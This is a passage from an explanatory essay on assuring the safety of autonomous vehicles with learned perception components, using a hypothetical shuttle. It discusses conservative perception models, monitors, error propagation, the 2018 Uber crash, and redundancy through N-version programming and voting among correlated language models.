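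The tables themselves have two further weaknesses. TaxiNet never read a left heading as right in 2,101 images, so the model gives this error a probability of zero, although by the 3/n rule the true probability could be as high as 1 in 700. A table also gives a single probability for a whole band, while the network may do much worse at one edge than at the other.

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) address both problems by replacing each probability with a range. They use confidence intervals to account for limited data, and a statistical model to estimate how detection changes within a band. In their main example, which resembles the shuttle, a car must brake automatically for an obstacle. In a driving simulator with the object detector YOLO11, their model's safety estimates were conservative, while simpler models sometimes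 made the car look safer than it was. They also prove that their model is conservative with high probability, provided the data represent the conditions of use.

Peper and colleagues developed a method that checks whether a new environment fits the measured error ranges. They tested it on a simulated vehicle that has to reach a target whose position it can only estimate. Their model guaranteed success in at least 58% of runs, provided the ranges applied. In the original environment, the vehicle always succeeded, and the method gave 65% to 78% confidence that the ranges still applied. In ten changed environments, the vehicle succeeded in 2.5% to 50.5% of runs, and the confidence was zero in all ten.

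This test was fairly easy because Peper and colleagues left out smaller changes they could not clearly classify as inside or outside the ranges. Those are also the changes operators are least likely to notice. The confidence figure is a median over all the vehicle's positions, so nearly half the positions may fit less well. A shuttle could pass such a check even if its detector had become much worse at one crossing. Engineers can raise the confidence by widening the error ranges, but wider ranges include worse behavior and so reduce the guaranteed success rate.

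The scenario method also requires knowing which condition applies. Watson and colleagues give the model car's controller a perfect detector of the current track segment. For the shuttle, engineers would have to account for errors in the component that recognizes fog or darkness, and that component may itself be learned. Watson and colleagues also assume that conditions change abruptly, but daylight fades gradually, and a table for "bright" or "dark" may not fit dusk.

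Another approach keeps the real network in the calculation and replaces only the camera. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) does this with a learned image generator, and compares the network's estimates from generated images with its estimates from images held back from training. As in proofs about a single network that use generated images, engineers have to check that the generated images represent real ones, including the rare images on which the network fails.

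Papers often leave such assumptions vague. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on verifying and controlling physical systems, and found that researchers often underspecified their assumptions about sensing and perception and rarely stated those about neural networks explicitly. A result about a model applies to the real vehicle only if these assumptions hold, so a reader who cannot identify them cannot judge whether the result applies.

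### Interactions that no contract mentions

Even when every stated assumption holds, the derived guarantee covers only the interactions that the contracts describe. Rushby therefore sees unexpected interactions as the main obstacle to deriving safety from components. Some occur through an unknown path between components, and others involve unexpected behavior on a known path.

Suppose the shuttle's passenger display runs on the same computer as the planner. The display's contract covers route maps and the planner's covers braking, but neither covers processor time. If the display software gets stuck and takes up all the processor time, the planner may command the brakes too late.

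Aircraft makers used to keep a fault in one function from stopping another by giving functions such as the autopilot their own computers. A faulty autopilot could send bad data to the flight management system, but it could not stop that system from calculating. Modern aircraft run many functions on shared computers and networks, so they rely on partitioning, which protects functions from each other as if each had its own machine. A small operating system stops one function from writing into another's memory or taking its processor time. Extra network components limit when each function can transmit. Engineers specify the permitted connections in a configuration file that can be many megabytes long.

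With partitioning, engineers can add a component without undoing what they have already proved about the others. But partitioning can guarantee only that information does not flow where it should not. It cannot show that the planner brakes at the right moment, since this depends on several components calculating correctly. It also cannot stop components from affecting each other physically. Hard braking tips the shuttle's nose down and changes what the camera sees, however well the software is isolated.

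Rushby recommends monitors that check what passes between components to guard against unexpected behavior on a known path. They make failures less frequent or less severe, often by shutting down a component that would otherwise misbehave, but they don't eliminate failures. A clean shutdown is valuable if the rest of the system copes well with it.

Engineers also need to find the assumptions, which is difficult when suppliers design components without knowing what they will connect to. Rushby suggests calculating the weakest assumption under which a component works. He gives the example of a self-checking pair, in which two identical processors perform the same calculation and shut down if their results differ. The pair can produce a wrong answer if both processors fail and give the same wrong result. An automated search found that this can also happen when both processors work correctly,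 if the part that distributes the input sends each a different wrong value and the two values happen to give the same result. Engineers can prevent this by having the processors compare their inputs as well as their results, but they still have to assume that the processors never both receive the same wrong input.

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues applied the idea to the taxiway system. They removed the camera and the network from the model and calculated which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe. They could not prove that TaxiNet produces only such sequences, so they proposed monitoring its output during operation. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues also stress that writing a contract for a learned component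 does not guarantee that the component meets it. They want the component to report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, rather than present a doubtful answer as fact.

A monitor on the taxiway can work from the estimates alone because, in the model, the aircraft's position follows from its starting point and the steering commands. The shuttle cannot calculate where pedestrians are in this way. An empty list looks the same whether the road is clear or the network has missed someone, so the shuttle's monitor needs another source of information, such as lidar.

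## How errors pass from one component to the next

The shuttle stops for a pedestrian only if its perception component, planner and brakes all work, so engineers say the three are in series. Adding their failure probabilities gave an upper limit of about 1.001 × 10⁻³ per demand on the shuttle's failure probability. If the three fail independently, the series formula (one minus the product of their probabilities of working) gives almost exactly the same figure.

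At 10 demands an hour, the system would fail dangerously about once every 100 hours. Perception causes almost all of these failures. A perfect planner would lengthen the average time between them by only about six minutes, while halving the perception component's miss rate would double that time. Even with perfect perception, the planner and brakes would still fail on about 1.1 demands in a million, which is 110 times the target.

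### What the series formula assumes

Whether the components fail independently matters little here, although it matters a great deal for components that back each other up. If the planner and the brakes failed only on demands that the perception component had missed, the result would be 1.000 × 10⁻³ instead of 1.001 × 10⁻³.

The formula also assumes that each component's measured figure still applies inside the system, which is more doubtful. Suppose the network detects the pedestrian but places them 4 meters too far away on one demand in 10,000. A test of the network counts this as a detection, and the planner brakes correctly for the distance it receives. If the shuttle stops too late each time, these demands add 10⁻⁴ to its failure probability. That is 100 times what the planner's own failures add, and neither component's figure includes it.

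Finally, the formula treats the shuttle as failing whenever a component fails, and only then. In practice, a later camera image may make up for an earlier miss, and the shuttle may fail even when every component meets its requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby count the loss of Air France flight 447 and the CrowdStrike software outage among failures caused by interactions, or by a component fault that interactions made worse.

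If the formula were the whole story, improving any component would also improve the system. With learned components, this is not always true.

### Repairing one component at a time

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) tested how improving one component of an image captioner affects the final captions. The captioner runs an object detector, a language model and a ranker in turn. For 1,000 images, they paid online workers to correct one component's output, passed the corrected output to the next component, and had workers rate the final captions. This avoided the expense of building a better version of each component just to see its effect.

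Every component was partly to blame for the caption about a blender on a cake. Reading the outputs therefore does not show which component engineers should improve first, and an experiment is needed to find out.

Another photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses on a keyboard. The detector wrongly listed a computer, and the caption was "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". After the computer was removed from the list, the new caption described "a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear". The language model gives a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so it produced a sentence about a person who wasn't there.

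| Output that workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Correcting the ranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse, because the language model could not always build a sensible sentence from the right verb and wrote, for example, "A woman holding an office". The drop was only seven images in 1,000 and could be chance, but the captions also got worse when workers corrected activities as well as objects.

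Even a corrected ranker can only choose among the captions it receives. For about a fifth of the images, none of its ten best candidates was satisfactory. Correcting all three components overcame this limit by giving the ranker better candidates.

The experiment was possible because the components exchange words, which people can read and correct. It would not work on the embeddings that pass between the parts of Waymo's model.

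### Improvements that defeat themselves

Nushi and colleagues left the later components unchanged. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows that retraining them on the improved output does not always help. The paper calls a change a self-defeating improvement if a component does better on its own test but a later component does worse, even after being retrained.

To explain how this happens, they compare a later component with the best one possible and divide the extra error into three parts:

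extra error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error.

Upstream error is the error that remains even if the later component makes the best possible use of its input. It can grow when the earlier component's test rewards the wrong thing. For example, a network that learns to separate cats from dogs may start to represent all dogs alike, and then no later component can tell the breeds apart. Approximation error grows when the later component is too simple to use the new input well, such as a classifier that can only draw a straight boundary when the data now require a curved one. Estimation error grows when the best use of the new input is harder to learn from the available examples.

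The benefit of improving one earlier component can also depend on which errors another makes. Suppose one network finds 90% of pedestrians, another finds 95%, and each finds the people the other misses. If engineers replace the first with a copy of the second, the first network's detection rate rises from 90% to 95%, but the two together now miss 5% of pedestrians instead of none.

Wu and colleagues then looked for the effect in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians with two cameras. A network estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the left and right images. A programmed step converts disparity to distance, and other networks detect objects in the resulting three-dimensional picture. They compared two versions of the disparity network, one trained to reduce errors in distance and the other to reduce errors in disparity. The second had a lower average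 error on the disparity test, 1.21 compared with 1.28.

They trained two kinds of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on the output of each version. The table gives each detector's average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when the detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there.

| Detector | First disparity network | "Improved" disparity network | Perfect disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
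| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Car detection scores fell by about a point with both detectors, which Wu and colleagues attribute to upstream error. The new network was more accurate within 20 meters, where error fell from 1.32 to about 1.2, but less accurate beyond that, where error rose from about 1.1 to about 1.2. Most cars were far away. The programmed conversion calculates distance by dividing a constant by disparity, so the same small disparity error causes a distance error about 16 times larger at 40 meters than at 10. The conversion was correct, but it magnified the long-range errors that the new network made more often.

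The pedestrian result has a different cause, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 meters, where the new network was better. Wu and colleagues suspected that distant pedestrians in the training data had become noisier, making it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they removed those examples, the new disparity network did help. Point-RCNN's score rose from 30.53 to 34.20, and Frustum PointNet's from 44.10 to 46.14. But Point-RCNN still scored slightly below its original 34.42.

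More recent work has found a similar gap between a component's score and its usefulness. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) compares nine detectors and reports that gains on the usual benchmarks may not appear under safety-oriented measures. Further training that gave more weight to safety improved results on both types of measure.

### Which errors change the action

Suppose the shuttle's cameras show 100 pedestrians for each one in its path. A network that detects 99% of all these pedestrians might miss only people on the sidewalk, or it might miss every person in the path. The shuttle's figure of one miss in 1,000 demands avoids this problem because it counts only pedestrians for whom the shuttle must brake, whereas standard benchmarks count every object.

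Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, weight each error by the effort it would demand. They calculate the hardest braking the car would have needed to avoid a missed object, and how much speed it would lose by braking for a phantom, an object that is not there. In their tests, between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error.

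Error counts could also rank two systems wrongly. On one dataset, a system called AB3DMOT reported fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint, about 36,000 against 40,000. But AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer, and braking for them would have reduced speed by about 50% more in total. The calculation gives only rough weights because it ignores lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were not in the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the calculation to find errors worth studying, not to certify safety.

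A more direct method is to run the planner. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared the braking commands that followed from low-resolution and higher-resolution images. The planner kept its speed, slowed down or braked hard, depending on the nearest danger in its path. On three datasets, the low-resolution detector led to the same command as the higher-resolution one on 92.7%, 85.3% and 78.8% of frames.

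Even these figures overstate the detector's performance. Only 10% to 24% of the frames required braking, so a detector that detected nothing would also have led to the right command on most of them. The comparison is also slightly unstable, since the command changed on about 1% of frames when Hoang and colleagues shifted the higher-resolution image by one pixel.

One program used the planner to choose where the detector should look more closely. It inserted a hypothetical object at one location after another and checked whether the planner's command would change. It then examined at higher resolution only the locations where the command would change and the detections that justified the current command. With about a quarter of the pixels, this gave the same command as the full higher-resolution image on 97.5% to 98.7% of frames.

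Measured against human labels, the new method also had a better overall braking score than the full image, 64.4 against 60.6. But it braked in only 64.8% of the episodes that required braking, against 67.9% for the full image. It scored higher because it braked unnecessarily less often, and the score weights missed and unnecessary braking equally. When Hoang and colleagues tuned the braking thresholds separately for each method, the new method missed fewer episodes than the full image, 80 against 89. So engineers who score perception by its effect on actions still have to decide how much worse missing a pedestrian is than stopping unnecessarily.

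Perception can be scored by its effect on the planner, but researchers disagree about how well this works. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020), people who judged detection errors agreed with such a score more often than with the usual scores. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) points out that an error can barely change the final plan but greatly change the costs the planner assigns to its options, and proposes measuring those costs too.

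*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) compared ordinary detection scores and a planner-based score with driving quality in a simulator. The planner-based score had a correlation of 0.78 with driving quality, and the ordinary scores correlated more strongly. The experiments used a single planner and a simple measure of driving quality. They are good evidence that better detectors generally lead to better driving, but weaker evidence about the rare errors that determine whether a shuttle meets a target of one failure in 100 million demands.

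### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

A component that controls a vehicle also influences its own future inputs. Suppose engineers train a network to steer by copying a human driver, and it sometimes makes a mistake in situations the human encountered. One mistake may take the vehicle away from the center of its lane, to a position where the human never drove. The network has no examples of how to recover from there, so it may make another mistake that takes the vehicle further off center.

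In the worst case, one mistake spoils every step that follows. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that over T steps, if each bad step costs at most 1,

cost of the network ≤ cost of the human + T²ε.

Suppose a network steers a car ten times a second for one minute, so the number of steps, T, is 600, and its error rate on recorded driving, ε, is one in 10,000. If mistakes had no lasting effect, the expected number of bad steps would be Tε, or 0.06. If one mistake can lead to others, it can be as high as T²ε, or 36. Accuracy on recorded driving can't distinguish between these cases, because the recordings don't show what happens after the network's own mistakes.

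Pomerleau had already encountered this problem with the steering network ALVINN. Careful human drivers rarely leave the center of the lane, so their recordings contained few examples of steering back to it. He therefore altered the recorded images to look as if the vehicle had drifted, and paired them with the steering needed to return.

A more general solution is DAgger, which Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. The network first learns from human driving. It then drives by itself, and an expert records what they would have done in each situation it reaches. Engineers add these examples to the training data, retrain the network, and repeat the process. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the network reaches, and u is the most that one mistake can add to that cost if the expert takes over afterward. If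 an expert could always recover within ten steps, the bound in the example would fall from 36 to 0.6.

Ross and colleagues tried this in a racing game on a track that floats in space. After 15 rounds, the network no longer fell off the track. A network trained only on human driving kept falling off, even with more data.

DAgger has an expert label the situations that an imperfect network reaches while driving, so engineers need a simulator or a safety driver. It also helps only with mistakes that leave time to recover. If the network keeps driving toward a pedestrian who is 3 meters away, even a perfect expert who takes over afterward may be unable to prevent a collision.

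Growth with the square of T is a worst case. In 2024 Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra proved that a network trained only on recordings can fall short of the expert by an amount that grows in proportion to T, if training uses a suitable measure of error and the network can represent the expert's behavior. A programmed steering formula that covers every position avoids the problem of missing examples, but it can still steer the vehicle to places where a learned perception component performs badly.

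### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, the modified Volvo was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash, but it still hit her at 39 miles an hour. The software's records show how it interpreted her:

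| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
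| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Classifying objects from sensor data is normally a learned task, but the rest of the sequence followed from rules that Uber's engineers had chosen.

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It reclassified the woman repeatedly, so it could not use her movement across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

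Uber's software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. A rule then suppressed braking for one second, because Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. When that second ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the braking the software was allowed to use could no longer prevent the crash. The software was designed to sound an alert and plan a gradual slowdown in such cases, instead of braking hard to make the impact less severe, and it did so here.

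The car was about 22 meters from the pedestrian when the emergency began. In a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, immediate braking at Uber's limit of 7 meters per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 miles an hour. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 miles an hour. Uber later allowed braking to build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 miles an hour.

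The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. This is the same kind of feature interaction that occurs between call forwarding and call waiting on a phone line. When Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, reproduced the crash with a dummy, a standard Volvo either avoided the collision or slowed down considerably.

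The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The NTSB also faulted Uber's risk assessment and supervision of operators. Uber's test vehicles had traveled the route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally met people crossing between intersections.

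After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. Uber reported that the revised software, when run on the sensor data from the crash, classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This test does not show how much the programmed rules alone contributed, because the new software also classified her correctly. But the sensors had recorded her moving from the turn lanes toward the car's lane, and a program that kept those positions could have predicted a crossing without knowing what she was. The original path prediction depended on stable classifications, which the classifier did not provide.

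## Using redundant and diverse components

In a series system such as the shuttle, one bad component is enough to cause a failure. Engineers can give the same task to several components instead, so that the system fails only when enough of them fail together. The theory goes back to *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, which the mathematician John von Neumann gave as lectures in 1952 and published in 1956.

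### Voting among unreliable parts

Von Neumann's basic device takes three copies of a signal and outputs whatever at least two of them agree on. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The vote is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If three copies of a component make errors independently and each is wrong once in 1,000 times, their majority vote is wrong about three times in a million. Voting makes errors more likely if each copy is wrong more than half the time.

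The voter can fail too. If it reverses its output with probability ε, the error becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³),

which is never less than ε. When a signal passes through many such votes in a row, its error settles at a low level only if ε is below 1/6. A voter that errs 8% of the time, for example, holds the error at about 10%. With a worse voter, the output gradually becomes as uninformative as a coin toss.

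Triplicating a whole machine in this way needs about three times as many parts for each further layer, which von Neumann considered impractical. He instead carried each signal on a large bundle of lines, and argued that with enough lines a machine made of fairly good parts could be as reliable as anyone wanted. The lines entering each vote had to be statistically independent, but splitting one line into three produces copies that are all right or all wrong together, so he shuffled the bundle before the next vote.

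For any odd number n of independent voters, the error is the sum of

C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. With a 5% error each, three voters are wrong together 0.7% of the time, five 0.1%, and 13 about once in a million.

Independence is often a reasonable assumption for hardware that wears out, but not always. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail together for the same reason.

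### A second detector for the shuttle

Three components are necessary to outvote a faulty one, but two are enough if the system has a safe response to disagreement. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red when their results differed. The shuttle could brake whenever either of two detectors reports a pedestrian, but it would then also brake for either detector's false alarms.

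Suppose the engineers add a second learned detector that misses only 1 demand in 10,000. If its misses are independent of the first detector's, both miss the same pedestrian on

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

of demands, which is still ten times the target for the whole shuttle. Without independence, the second factor has to be the probability that the second detector misses a pedestrian whom the first has already missed. If that is 5%, the result is

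10⁻³ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁵,

or 500 times the independent figure and 5,000 times the target.

If a second detector finds 19 of every 20 pedestrians the first one misses, the pair still misses half as many pedestrians as the second detector would alone. To meet the target, the second detector could miss only one in 100,000 of the pedestrians the first one misses, which is a tenth of its miss rate for pedestrians in general. It is unlikely to do that well if the first detector missed them because they were hard to see.

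### Programs that fail together

In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, and the system votes on the results. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

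The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already run several million tests. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. More than one program failed on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program also failed on all of the same inputs.

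About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong result after rounding. Others, checking whether three points lie on a line, overlooked one of the two possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these faults, since they had corrected it after an earlier experiment.

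Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how people who work separately can still produce programs that fail together. Let θ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on a particular input. If two programs come from programmers chosen at random, both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

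P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the probability of a shared failure if the components fail independently. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty makes shared failures more common.

Suppose the shuttle has two detectors that miss demands only in low sun, which accounts for 1% of demands, and each misses a tenth of those. Each then misses 1 demand in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses are independent within the low-sun demands, both miss the same demand 1 time in 10,000, which is 100 times the one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall rates.

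Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the effect with an invented case in which about 99% of inputs cause no failures and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. The system would need 17 programs to bring its failure probability below 10⁻⁹, compared with five if the programs failed independently. If some inputs cause most programs to fail, adding voters can't remove those failures and can make the system worse.

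### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avižienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, was the main critic of the 1986 experiment. He and his former students objected that the programs were small class projects, with too little testing and no disciplined method. In their own experiment, with six programs in six languages, they had found very few identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that two programs can fail on the same input without having identical faults, so counting identical faults does not test independence. The UCLA team had not published failure rates. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less freedom to write different programs. NASA researchers, using 20 programs and a method close to UCLA's, had since also found that failures were not independent.

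Knight and Leveson's reply is convincing on independence, although they concede that all of these experiments used students. It also shows that majority voting helped. The average program failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, while the average group of three failed on 4 in 100,000. That is about an 18-fold improvement, but if the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average group would have failed on only about one input in a million. Eight of the 27 programs failed less often alone than the average group of three, so the money for two extra programs might have been better spent on testing a single program or proving it correct. Knight and Leveson knew of only one university experiment that had compared voting with such alternatives.

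### Language models that make the same mistakes

Cost used to limit N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models can now write many versions cheaply. Whether this helps depends on how differently the models fail.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined three datasets: 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and 20 models' ratings of 1,800 résumé-job pairs. For the questions, they measured how often each pair of models chose the same answer when both were wrong.

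When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random errors would match a third of the time, since each question has three wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong answers, the models' errors matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. But two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong.

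More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for whether the models shared a company and, where known, an architecture. By their estimates for Helm, two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. Some of this may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two good models will agree wherever the key is wrong. If the pattern is real, replacing the members of a voting group with better models lowers each member's error rate but makes the remaining errors harder to outvote.

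The measure does not apply directly to the shuttle. It counts how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which matters for voting because scattered errors rarely form a majority. A pedestrian detector can miss someone in only one way, so the relevant measure for two detectors is how often both miss the same person. The study shows that separately developed networks can have a lot in common, but it gives no figure for detectors.

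### Checking a claim about eleven voters

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, propose that several language models vote on each step of a longer task, with a target of at most 3.4 errors per million steps. They state that 11 voters with a 5% error rate can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 between their errors. Readers can check this with the paper's own formula. It assumes that with probability ρ, the correlation, all the voters behave as one and are wrong with probability p, and that otherwise they err independently:

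error = (1 − ρ) × (error of independent voters) + ρ × p.

These are the results for p = 0.05:

| Correlation ρ | Errors per million, 11 voters | Errors per million, 13 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.0001 | 10.8 | 6.0 |
| 0.01 | 506 | 501 |
| 0.08 | 4,005 | 4,001 |
| 0.99 | 49,500 | 49,500 |

Eleven voters miss the target even with no correlation, and at a correlation of 0.01 they miss it by a factor of about 150. At 0.99 they are hardly better than a single model, which makes 50,000 errors per million. Patel and colleagues seem to have rearranged the formula incorrectly. Their expression for the largest tolerable correlation, ρ, actually gives the smallest acceptable value of 1 − ρ. Thirteen voters meet the target only if the correlation is below about 0.00005.

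The paper reports an error correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families, which would mean about 4,000 errors per million. This figure is only illustrative, because the same pairwise correlation could produce a higher or lower rate depending on how the errors are grouped. The paper's headline result of 3.4 errors per million is a prediction rather than a count of observed errors, since according to the appendix, the error figures follow from the formula for independent voters.

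### Different sensors and networks

Engineers can deliberately make versions diverse by developing them with different methods. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to this case. The variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which measures whether the inputs that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other. The covariance can be negative, in which case the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

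The main argument for combining different sensors is that they have different weaknesses. A camera has trouble in the dark, while lidar supplies its own light. But heavy fog affects both, and neither can detect a person hidden behind a parked van. Two networks that use the same camera share every weakness of its images, and they may share others too. Bloomfield and Rushby point to research on small, deliberate changes to images that can mislead many different classifiers.

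Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that combining diverse components usually helps, and cite evidence that groups of perception networks are more reliable than their members. Showing how much it helps in a particular system is difficult. They see no strong reason to expect the components to fail independently, because some situations are hard for any network to interpret. Their example is a Cruise robotaxi that in 2023 ran over a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its path. They doubt that any set of test data would have included such a case, so even two teams working completely separately could both leave it out.

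The system also has to combine the results well. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the unstable classifications before the Uber crash in Tempe partly to the way the software combined data from the car's cameras, radar and lidar, giving priority first to one and then to another. The car therefore lost much of the benefit of having diverse sensors.

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a design that keeps a single model of the surroundings, uses it to predict what each sensor should detect next, and corrects the model when a prediction is wrong. If a car ahead disappears from view, for instance, the system can infer that an unrecognized object, such as a white truck against a bright sky, is in the way. They think this could justify modest confidence in perception, but not enough for safety by itself.

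### Measuring what diversity adds

To measure the benefit for the shuttle, engineers run both detectors on the same recorded demands, have people label the pedestrians, and count how often the second detector misses someone the first has missed. If the second detector finds all of the first 60 pedestrians that the first one missed, the 3/n rule lets the engineers claim with 95% confidence that it misses at most 5% of such pedestrians. Since the first detector misses one demand in 1,000, collecting 60 misses takes about 60,000 demands, or 6,000 hours on the route. A second detector with a true miss rate of 5% would usually miss at least one of the 60, so the engineers need a better detector or more data to support the 5% claim.

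Without the labels, engineers can count only the cases in which the detectors disagree, and these never include a pedestrian whom both have missed. Knight and Leveson found the same flaw in two earlier experiments on N-version programming, which had accepted an output as correct whenever two programs agreed. The flaw also appears in studies that use one language model to grade another. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 49 such studies in medicine, 13 of which involved no human experts, in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*. They warn that a judge trained on the same data as the model it grades has the same gaps in its knowledge, so high agreement may mean only that both miss the same errors.

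Showing independence takes far more data than showing a modest benefit. The engineers would have to show that the second detector misses only 1 in 10,000 of the pedestrians the first misses. That takes 30,000 misses by the first detector, or about 340 years of continuous driving. Showing that the pair meets the target of 10⁻⁸ would take about 3,400 years, which is no faster than testing the whole shuttle. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such levels, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to justify the assumption.

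Engineers can still reduce shared failures without measuring them precisely. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers search systematically for causes that could disable several parts at once, then change the design to remove those causes. For the shuttle's detectors, such a search would cover shared training data, labeling rules, power supplies and lenses, as well as weather that affects both sensors.

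A second detector that misses 5% of what the first one misses would reduce dangerous failures from about one every 100 hours to one every 2,000. That improvement is well worth having, and engineers could confirm it with months of recordings. The remaining factor of 5,000 would have to come from other measures, such as narrower operating conditions or a second channel so simple that it may contain no faults.

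## Putting a simple guard around a learned component

A guard checks another component's output during operation and overrides it when the check fails. This is often much easier than producing the output. For example, planning a smooth path through a crowd takes complicated software, but a program that brakes whenever something is closer than the stopping distance can be very short. A second pedestrian detector, by contrast, has to solve the same difficult problem as the first, so both can miss the same pedestrians.

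### The Simplex architecture

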